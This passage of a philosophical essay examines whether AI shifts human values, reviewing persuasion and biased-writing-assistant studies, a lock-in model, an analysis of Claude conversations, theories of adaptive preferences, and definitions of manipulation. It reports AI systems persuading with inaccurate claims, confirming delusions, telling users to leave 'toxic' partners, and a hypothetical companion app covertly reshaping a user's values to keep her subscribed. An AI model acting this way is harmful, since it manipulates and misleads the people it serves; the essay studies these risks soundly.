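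The strongest reply to the reflexivity problem, which Kulveit and colleagues give in a footnote, is that we can still study how a culture affects welfare. People do not have to learn from their culture that pain is bad. If people who confided in an AI slept worse or died younger, a doctor could find this out without first deciding what a good friendship is. The finding would hold even if everyone approved of confiding in AI. If everyone also did it, the cause would be harder to identify because there would be no unaffected group for comparison, but doctors could still compare people's health with older records.

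The welfare reply covers only some of what people care about. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI takes over most economic decisions without reducing anyone's quality of life below today's level. They still call this an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing. A study of health and suffering would not detect that loss. We could widen the definition of welfare to include control over one's life, or close relationships, but then we would have to decide how much these things matter, and that is the kind of judgement that may have drifted. A narrower definition of welfare is therefore less affected by culture but misses more losses.

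### When nobody would notice

Value drift would go completely unnoticed only if many conditions held at once. Nearly everyone who changed would have to forget the change or die, and nobody could consult old records. The values people kept would have to shift in the same direction or change their meaning. No minority or foreign country could still live by the old standard and be willing to say so, and the change could not cause obvious illness or suffering. It's hard to think of a change that has met all these conditions, though we would be unlikely to know about one that had.

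The town does not meet these conditions. After twenty years, 40% of residents still take their dilemmas to other people, so there are plenty of potential critics. Many older residents remember how things were. We also know that the figure used to be 70%, so someone must have asked residents and recorded their answers.

The residents could still be very bad at reporting their own part in the change. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, nobody moves or dies, and 300 switch from people to AI while nobody switches the other way. If they reported their own changes as poorly as the American voters did, 27 of the 300 would say they had switched, and 28 of the other 700 would wrongly say the same. An interviewer arriving after the twenty years could not tell the 27 from the 28 without the residents' original answers.

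If the same change took eighty years and happened in every country, few people alive would remember its start, and foreigners would have changed too. Criticism would depend mostly on records, on any minorities that had kept the old standard, and on whether the change had made people ill or unhappy. If the change were painless and no such minorities remained, people could find it only in the records, and they would have to care enough about the old standard to look.

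## What is known about AI's effect on what people value?

No one has followed a real population for twenty years, as we imagined doing with the town. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so researchers have had less than four years to study how conversational AI affects its users. Most have measured things that are easier to measure than values, such as people's opinions on a policy, how they write, or how readily they ask a chatbot who is in the right. All of these could change while a person's values stayed the same, though such changes may also be the start of a change in values.

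### Changing people's minds on an issue

AI can change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

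The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. So the AI may have mostly changed people's beliefs about the policies, correctly or not, rather than their values.

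The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, while professional canvassers persuaded people to give 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

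But people who use chatbots rarely have just one conversation. Nobody knows whether the effects of several conversations add up. If the remaining 1.9 points from each one did, about seven conversations would leave a lasting change as large as the immediate effect of one. These persuaders also argued for positions the researchers had set in advance, whereas ordinary users discuss many topics with several chatbots. If the chatbots push people in different directions, individuals may change a lot while the population's average stays the same.

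### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant's bias affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

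Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (March 2026). The study had 2,582 participants, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who saw biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Scientific American reports that they tended not to think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. Neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards reduced the effect.

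This resembles, on a small scale, the unnoticed change that worries Sahoo. The students in the 1973 bussing experiment also lost track of their old opinions, though, so AI may not be unusually good at changing opinions without people noticing. But it reaches far more people than that experiment did. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci said that AI writing assistants are already in Gmail, Google Docs and social media. If many people used the same biased assistant, its effects on their opinions would not cancel out.

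The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose. Ordinary ones are probably less one-sided, but they are unlikely to be neutral. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that an assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer, and that even apparently neutral models have systematic political and moral biases. It also describes how assistants may influence writers, who stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the AI's. The writers are still making choices, which may be why they don't feel influenced.

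Deeper attitudes may be harder to change. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites earlier research that people revise weaker attitudes when they get credible new information, while implicit biases may shift briefly but are hard to change meaningfully. Values held since childhood may be just as hard to change with a few suggested sentences.

People sometimes notice what AI does to their writing and accept it anyway. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers using AI were more opinionated, competent, positive and demographically privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text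 after learning about them. They were less willing to accept text from models trained to reduce the distortions.

A company that looked only at which text these writers chose would never have learned of their complaint. The distortions could also affect people who never use AI, because we learn what our neighbours think partly from what they write. In a further test, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found the writing more persuasive when the AI distorted it more.

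### Whether people become more alike

Minorities and foreigners can preserve an older standard only while they differ from everyone else. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) provides some evidence that AI reduces such differences in writing. But people can write in a more Western style without adopting Western values.

AI's influence could build up if AI also learned from the people it had influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), models this mathematically. Each person in the model makes their own noisy measurements of some quantity and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. People treat this report as independent evidence, although their own beliefs went into it, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident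 beliefs, and the process repeats.

Suppose there are n users. The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's a weight of b, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the confidence in a belief by

n × a × b

If the number of users multiplied by the two weights is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, confidence grows so quickly that new measurements hardly matter, and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are 0.2, which gives a product of 4, but not when both are 0.05, which gives 0.25.

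Whether a chatbot with millions of users is past this threshold depends on how much weight it gives each user. If it averages them, giving each a weight of 1/n, the product is just b, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group, and that fact-checking and AI's other sources of knowledge could also prevent lock-in. The model is also about a quantity that has a true value, whereas it is hard to say what would count as measuring whether friendship matters more than ambition.

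They next simulated 100 people with a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, which also played an authority that summarised the group's views. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline would be good for future young people. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people because one model played every part, so the agreement may reflect that model's tendencies.

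Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 real users had over a year on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They arranged the concepts people mentioned in a tree, from general to specific, and treated two concepts as further apart when the smallest branch containing both was larger. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in this measure turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version. In an analysis of only the heaviest users that controlled for user identity, all six diversity measures pointed towards a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

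Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened. They cite a 2018 paper by Hausman and Rapson on a general weakness of such designs, which is that a change that seems to be due to the update can be due to something else that happened at the time. What people type also differs from what they value, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as devout as before.

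Laboratory experiments can rule out such coincidences, but they often involve simpler judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, and interacting with it made their judgements more biased. This shows that people can adopt an AI's bias, but few people are deeply committed to judgements of this kind.

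### Asking a chatbot who is right

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people hand their judgement over to AI. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had reasons both to play the problem down and to find it.

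They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her realising, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misrepresents her position. (Whether anyone can identify an "inauthentic" judgement without some baseline is a question for later.)

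A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion rather than actual harm. After a smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential to distort a user's view of reality was severe if the AI confirmed delusions or made up information. The potential to distort value judgements was mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion on values, moderate if the AI became the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically left moral judgement to it. The potential to distort actions was severe if the user handed the AI many decisions in several areas of life.

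Over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test with only four levels, because a grader who always answered "mild" would fail only on severe cases. Claude was also grading conversations with Claude. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes the more general situation in which researchers measure a culture with technology that is also changing it.

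Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The town's dilemmas are about relationships, so the average across all conversations is a poor guide to them.

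In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" In some severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Users rarely disagreed.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 0.048% of conversations, users adopted distorted beliefs, and most of these users went on believing them. In another 0.018%, users acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it because it didn't sound like them. They found no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. But their method could only detect a distortion if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would be among the least likely to do so.

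To look for a trend, they graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. Conversations shifted towards personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings. Claude may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes, so that people had fewer reasons to rate other conversations and these became a larger share of the sample. It isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from the data.

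Users gave conversations flagged for any of the three kinds of distortion a thumbs up more often than average. They also rated conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs unusually highly, but gave unusually low ratings to those with signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it is unclear whether users liked the distortion or something else, and they had no alternative for comparison.

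This matters because AI companies often use people's approval to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and can serve as a reward in training. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

These conversations do not by themselves show value drift. A woman who asks Claude whether she was unfair to her sister may care about fairness as much as she always has, and the study did not follow individual users across conversations. It does show that some people already let an AI settle questions they might otherwise have talked through with friends, working out their values in the process.

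### Measuring values directly

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured the values of 200 adults with a questionnaire built on Schwartz's theory of values. Participants completed it three times, each time after reading and answering a request for advice about a dilemma. In the second round, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before replying, while a comparison group read a fixed answer written by AI. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus, such as achievement, and away from values that concern other people. Because the comparison group also read AI-written advice, the experiment would have missed any effect of reading such advice without a conversation.

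The change was temporary, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that lasted. If other researchers can replicate this, it will be much better evidence for value drift than experiments on policy opinions. With only one recent study supporting each result, it is too early to say whether AI's effects on values usually last. Even lasting effects on individuals would change a population's values only if enough people had conversations that pushed them in a similar direction.

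### What this means for the five-step argument

There is now good evidence that AI changes culture, at least in how people write and which opinions they express, but much less that it changes the standards people use to judge those changes. There seems to be no evidence yet, for instance, that people who rely on AI for advice come to expect less of their friends. An experiment that makes someone more favourable to the death penalty doesn't show whether she would judge AI's place in her life differently.

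The evidence on whether people feel a loss is mixed. Participants in Williams-Ceci's study did not notice that their opinions had shifted, but writers in Röttger's study disliked some of the changes AI made to their writing, and some Claude users bitterly regretted messages they had sent. People who don't notice an influence on their opinion of standardised testing might still miss a lost friendship.

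The last step in the argument is that safeguards which wait for complaints may fail. Nobody has tested this on a whole society. The thumbs-up button is a small-scale version of such a safeguard, and it only partly worked. Users gave lower ratings to conversations they came to regret, but a company relying on their ratings would have concluded that the flagged conversations were better than average.

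## When should a preference formed by circumstances be distrusted?

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this fable in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain "adaptive preferences", which people form in response to the options they have or lack. The fox has learned nothing new about how the grapes taste and has stopped wanting them only because he can't have them. If the residents of the town came to approve of confiding in an AI in a similar way, their approval would be no better evidence of whether the practice is good than the fox's opinion is of how the grapes taste.

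Elster contrasted unconscious adaptation with "character planning", in which someone recognises that an option is closed to her and deliberately trains herself to want something else. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) gives the example of a fox that can't reach the grapes and sets out to develop a taste for a sweeter fruit that hangs lower. Elster thought that character planning was compatible with autonomy but that unconscious adaptation was not. He also noticed that people who adapt tend to give up more than they need to, and that adaptation usually works by lowering their opinion of what they can't have.

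The fox and the planner are both responding to a limit, but so is nearly everyone else. People's preferences depend on what they can reasonably expect to get and on what they are good at. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of a child who wants to fly like a bird and gives up the idea, which is good for him even if he never consciously decides to. Schools also shape some preferences on purpose, such as those for fairness and tolerance, and *Constructive Alignment* traces the case for doing so back to Aristotle. If adaptation alone were reason to distrust a preference, we would have to distrust nearly all of them, including the town's old preference for taking dilemmas to other people, which residents formed when they had no alternative.

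We therefore need a test for which preferences formed by circumstances to distrust. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes several responses that philosophers tend to call by one name. Imagine a resident whose brother has moved abroad and is rarely free to talk. She might stop wanting his advice because wanting it made her miserable. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, and defends it even when the person is only half aware of doing it. She might instead decide that his advice was never any good, which is sour grapes and involves a belief she has no evidence for. Or she might conclude that her troubles aren't worth anyone's time. This is resignation, in which she still wants his advice but no longer thinks that her wanting it matters. She stops ringing him in all three cases, so her phone records can't show us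 which response she had.

### Explanations that have to stay hidden

The fox changed his mind unconsciously, but that alone does not make his new preference suspect. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten their autonomy. He instead distrusts a preference if its holder is *necessarily* unaware of what explains it, meaning that this influence would no longer explain the preference if she knew about it. He calls this covert influence.

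Colburn illustrates covert influence with a cinema that inserts single-frame adverts for ice cream into a film. Viewers come out wanting ice cream and assume they want it because it is nice. If one of them learned that the adverts were her only reason, she would either find a better reason or start to regard the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the adverts would no longer explain a preference she sincerely held. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that their height is his only reason for thinking so. A character planner knows what she is doing, so her preference passes the test. An influence can be covert without anyone hiding it, which distinguishes covert influence from manipulation.

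Colburn's test would distinguish between neighbours in the town who have identical habits. One resident prefers the AI because it answers at three in the morning and never gets tired of her. She can know this and still prefer it. Another thinks the AI is wiser than his brother, but he likes it because it flatters him. He could not go on thinking it wiser if he saw that flattery was his only evidence. Colburn also allows that a character planner may use covert means if she openly decides to use them. So a resident could ask an AI to make her rely less on her brother, by methods she didn't understand, and the change would still be her own doing.

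If we applied the test by telling residents what had influenced them and they kept their preferences, we still wouldn't know whether they had good reasons all along or had just made some up. People are very good at finding reasons, as many participants in the park experiment did for the opposite of their own views. Explaining the bias to Williams-Ceci's participants afterwards did not undo its effect on their attitudes.

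The test also misses cases that involve no hidden influence. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln in India, where women earned less than men for heavier work. Jayamma knew this and did not complain, because she thought it could not be changed. Most people would still hesitate to call the arrangement acceptable just because she put up with it.

Some philosophers would rather ask whether a person would keep a preference than where she got it. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She now loves the game and would be badly hurt if somebody banned her from playing. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) uses the agent's own appraisal of her preference as the test. This seems right for Amy. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman who doesn't want to wash the dishes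 but has been brought up to wish she were more obedient. The test is less reassuring in her case, because her upbringing has also shaped the standard she would use to appraise her preference.

### Learning to want too little

The economist Amartya Sen came to the problem by studying poverty. He cited a 1944 survey of widows and widowers in India, taken after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although the widows had more malnutrition and related illness. The widows had learned to expect little, so a government that allocated doctors according to complaints would have sent nearly all of them to the widowers.

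Sen concluded that we should judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are. Nussbaum went further and listed central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments. She thinks a preference is suspect if it rejects something on the list, however the person came to hold it. She gives the example of videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, made to show women their options. Most of us would call the result progress, but we would not if equally effective videos had taught women to stay indoors all day. She concludes that we are judging what the women came to want, and that the process matters only so far as it tends to produce better preferences.

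Content alone can't show whether a preference should be distrusted either. A monk and a poor woman in a patriarchal society may both prefer to live without comforts, but only her preference seems suspect. Nussbaum's approach also looks circular, because her list of central capabilities is supposed to rest on agreement among people with reliable preferences, but people count as reliable only if they value what is on the list. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this approach would dismiss the preferences of many disabled people who like their lives as they are. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies that most of these people have and value the central capabilities in a different form, as when a deaf and blind writer describes a world rich in touch.

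The same paper suggests a way out of the circle, which is to discount someone's rejection of a central capability only if she has never had the chance to exercise it. The monk has had comforts and given them up, so his opinion counts. The paper also separates what is best for someone in her situation from what she is entitled to, since an adaptive preference might be unreliable about only one of them. A widow who gives her food to her children may be choosing rationally, and her choice may be a good guide to what is best for her in a terrible situation, but it doesn't follow that widows are entitled to less food than widowers. A government can therefore ignore her contentment when it allocates food, and it doesn't have to call her irrational to do so.

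The list was supposed to provide a standard that doesn't depend on what people are used to, but *What are Adaptive Preferences?* makes its contents depend on the reasonable expectations of those who draw it up. People in the sixteenth century did not have adaptive preferences merely because they accepted a level of health we would find appalling, since they couldn't reasonably expect better. This makes sense for medicine, where expectations have risen, but expectations can also fall. If the town's residents gradually stopped expecting friends to help them think through a divorce, the people drawing up the next list might leave that help out. The standard would then have drifted with the residents, and nobody who lacked such help would count as deprived.

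The town would probably meet the standards on Nussbaum's list as it stands anyway. A resident can have deep emotional attachments and still ask an AI whether to report a colleague. Nussbaum also wants governments to provide capabilities without making anyone use them, so a resident who could call her brother but never does has lost nothing that the list protects.

### Combining the tests

The philosopher Serene Khader considers both what a preference is for and how it was formed. By her definition, quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in conditions that do. The word "basic" matters because Khader thinks cultures agree much more about what it takes to live tolerably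 than about what it takes to live well.

Under Khader's definition, the monk's preference is not suspect because he could have lived comfortably, and neither is that of the child who gave up flying, because people flourish on the ground. The widows who neglect their health would probably meet all three conditions, unless they were making a sacrifice they would also make in better times. Most of the town's residents would not meet them, because they are not living in deprivation and asking an AI for advice does not stop anyone from living tolerably. But a resident might have begun confiding in an AI because she had nobody else, and have since stopped seeing anyone at all. If she would have preferred company when it was available, her preference fits the definition quite well.

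Khader's third condition depends on a guess about how someone would have turned out in a different life. We can sometimes test such a guess by experiment, as Chen and Yang did with the Beijing students. For a woman of sixty, the guess is mostly speculation, and people who speculate about what others would want if they were better off tend to reach conclusions that flatter themselves.

### Who has the deformed preferences?

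In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader collects examples of how researchers write about women and girls in poor countries. One wrote that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they are "unable to negotiate and make decisions". Elsewhere, she warns against mistaking an obstacle in someone's circumstances for a defect in her psychology. An outsider may also miss a trade-off that someone is making, or fail to recognise a good life because it looks unfamiliar.

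Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks Nussbaum made this sort of mistake about Jayamma. Baber defends the view that people are better off when they get more of what they prefer, and she argues that critics confuse preferences with cravings. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given adequate information. The fox lost his craving for the grapes, but he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach, so he preferred them all along and deceived himself about it. Jayamma, in Baber's reading, would gladly have taken a better job, but none was available, so she chose not to spend her days angry about it.

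Nussbaum also met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to. She took this as evidence that the programme had changed their preferences. Baber thinks it instead gave them information about what they could get. If Baber is right, we can criticise these women's conditions using the preferences they already had, without an outside list of what people need.

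Baber accepts that some people have adaptive preferences but thinks they are less common than philosophers suppose. The evidence is mixed. LibreTexts describes Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that past disadvantage strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. It also quotes Clark, whose review of evidence from poor countries found only limited support for adaptation.

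Baber's account suggests testing the town's residents by offering them the alternative, perhaps a brother with plenty of free time, and seeing whether they take it. But it is hard to tell when they have adequate information. Many of the Beijing students came to value foreign news only after months of encouragement. The encouragement may have created the preference, or, as Baber could say, they may have preferred foreign news all along without knowing what it was like. If people can learn what an option is like only through an experience that also changes them, there may be no fact about what they "really" preferred beforehand. And if AI changed the residents' dispositions thoroughly enough, they would turn down the brother, and Baber's theory would give no reason to distrust their preference.

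Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, makes the complaint about disrespect more precise. She distinguishes between letting people live by their own convictions and recognising that those convictions have value. Nussbaum does the first, because her list requires governments to offer opportunities without forcing anyone to take them. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum fails to do the second, because an official list of central goods implies that anyone who rejects one of them is mistaken. Terlazzo thinks Khader's theory has the same problem, since it also relies on an account of what is good for people whether or not they agree.

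Khader argues that a development worker who suspects that women have adaptive preferences should first talk with them about how those preferences affect their lives, and then work out with them what to change, if anything. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* says that the approach is meant to help people achieve their own deeply held desires for flourishing. These conversations give the women a chance to correct a mistaken diagnosis, though someone still has to decide which preferences to suspect. Terlazzo would prefer not to rely on an objective good, and has since developed an account based on autonomy. In her account, a preference is not adaptive if the person has kept it after reflecting on valuable alternatives, but someone has to decide which alternatives are valuable.

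The town's residents would respond badly if the council told them they had adaptive preferences. The council could hold Khader's sort of discussion instead, but if most residents took their dilemmas to an AI, many would probably have asked it what to say at the meeting, so the discussion could also reflect the AI's influence.

### What adaptation is evidence of

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that the focus on adaptation is a mistake. If the standard examples are problematic, he says, it can't be because they are adaptive. This seems plausible when we compare two women who are hungry but content, one who stopped wanting more food and one who never wanted much. It would be odd to feed only the first. The problem in both cases is the hunger, and in the fox's case it is the unfounded belief about the grapes.

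A reply called *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences contain a special error, because people change the meaning of the reasons they give for them. The fox would make this error if "sour" gradually came to mean "too high up". So would residents who still put friendship first but now counted an AI as a friend. Dorsey could answer that equivocation is an error in anyone's reasoning, whether or not they have adapted.

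Dorsey's argument seems sound as a claim about what makes a preference bad. But adaptation is still a reason to treat contentment as weak evidence, which was Sen's point about the widows. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the town's change is equally likely to have been good or bad. If residents would approve of a good change with probability 0.9 and of a bad one with probability 0.3, their approval should raise her confidence that the change was good from 50% to 75%. If they adapt so readily that they would approve of either with probability 0.9, she should stay at 50%. Their approval is then not evidence either way, though people who worry about value drift sometimes write as though it were evidence that the change was bad.

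To find out whether the change was good, she needs some other test. Tests of how a preference formed are either too broad, like the one that makes hunger suspect, or too narrow, like the one that doesn't cover Jayamma's case. Tests of a preference's content need a standard from outside the culture, but the people who write that standard have a culture too. Khader's combination makes fewer mistakes than either kind of test alone, but it still needs an account of flourishing. That need matters much less when the question is whether people should starve, which almost every culture answers the same way, than when the question is whom to ask about a marriage.

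### The fox with plenty to eat

The fox and the widows lacked something, whereas the town's residents have gained an option and still have their brothers. The philosophers discussed here wrote mostly about poverty, oppression and things out of reach, so applying their theories to a cheap and plentiful option goes beyond what they argued. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* comes close when it mentions people who prefer the music they have been exposed to. Such a preference may be a poor guide to what they would enjoy most, but the paper doesn't treat it as a matter of justice.

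Abundance works differently. If the fox had a bowl of sweets under his vine, and the grapes hung just low enough to reach with a good jump, he would soon stop bothering with the grapes. He wouldn't have to believe anything false about them, and might say accurately that grapes are nice but sweets are less trouble. Colburn would find nothing hidden, Khader no deprivation, and Baber a fox who has what he prefers. They may all be right. Similarly, people stopped scrubbing clothes by hand when washing machines arrived, and few want to go back.

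Talking things over with a friend, unlike scrubbing clothes, depends on other people continuing to do it. If the share of residents who take their dilemmas to other people falls from 70% to 40%, and residents have as many dilemmas as before, the number of dilemmas people in the town hear falls by about 43%. They get less practice at listening, and they may start to find it strange when someone asks for advice. A resident who would still rather talk to a person then has fewer good people to talk to. Most residents have plenty of options, but they have unintentionally reduced hers. If she now decides that people give bad advice anyway, she is in much the same position as the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

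*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* adapts Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to AI by asking whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. It warns that an AI could do what a person asks while gradually narrowing her ability to want anything else. These questions fit the town better than questions about malnutrition, and the answers may depend on when a resident was born. The adults who switched to AI had spent years confiding in other people, so they knew what they were giving up. If their children grow up where hardly anyone confides in other people, they may hold the same preference without ever having tried the alternative. If we discount a rejection only when the person never had the chance to try what they rejected, we would rely on the parents' preference but not the children's.

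## When is shaping someone's values manipulation?

Suppose a woman in the town subscribes to a companion app, an AI system that talks to her every evening as a friend would. Two years later she values solitude more than she used to. She turns down most invitations and thinks that people who always need company are a bit weak. She has lost nothing she still wants, so most tests for adaptive preferences would not classify her preferences as adaptive. But if it turned out that the app's maker had changed her values to keep her subscribing, many people would say that it had manipulated her and that her contentment didn't excuse it.

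The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that the word "manipulation" usually expresses disapproval. Philosophers disagree about which influences deserve that label, but they mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Their judgment of the app depends on what the company did and whether anyone there meant to do it.

### Three definitions and one app

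Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Suppose the company has worked out from the woman's messages that she feels awkward after parties, and has the app mention embarrassing moments shortly before her friends tend to ring. She doesn't know the timing is deliberate, so this is a clear case of hidden influence. Researchers still use similar definitions. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them.

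But people can manipulate each other openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see what he is doing. The companion app could do the same by telling the woman how lonely it will be without her if she goes out, even if she knows the company wrote the line to keep her at home.

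A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that if Janice couldn't resist the guilt, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she just acted on a bad reason. That seems a strained description of a guilt trip. Klenk also points out that, on this view, someone who sees through the influence hasn't been manipulated. Whether the company manipulated the woman would then depend partly on how alert she was, and governments might conclude that they should educate users rather than regulate companies. Education may not help much, since warning people about biased writing assistants did not stop the assistants from shifting their opinions.

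The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different definition in 1996. In his view, our beliefs should ideally be true, we should want what we have reason to want, and our emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account "influencer-centered" and considers it the most significant of the recent ones. By this definition, the company's staff are manipulating the woman if they believe that a good life needs friends and still make her want to be alone. If they sincerely believe that friends are a distraction, making her want to be alone is not manipulation in itself, but doing so by lying to her or stirring up fears they know to be groundless still would be.

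Mike is a counterexample to this definition too, because he thinks Janice *ought* to feel guilty, so by his own ideals he is improving her emotions. Barnhill solves this by using ideals that are really in the target's interest, but then somebody has to decide whether solitude is in the woman's interest, which brings back the dispute over Nussbaum's list. Manipulation can also improve people's attitudes. Suppose the woman had been trying for years to go out less, and the app secretly tried to help by mentioning, before each party, how tired the last one had left her. She could reasonably feel manipulated even though everything it said was true and she got what she wanted.

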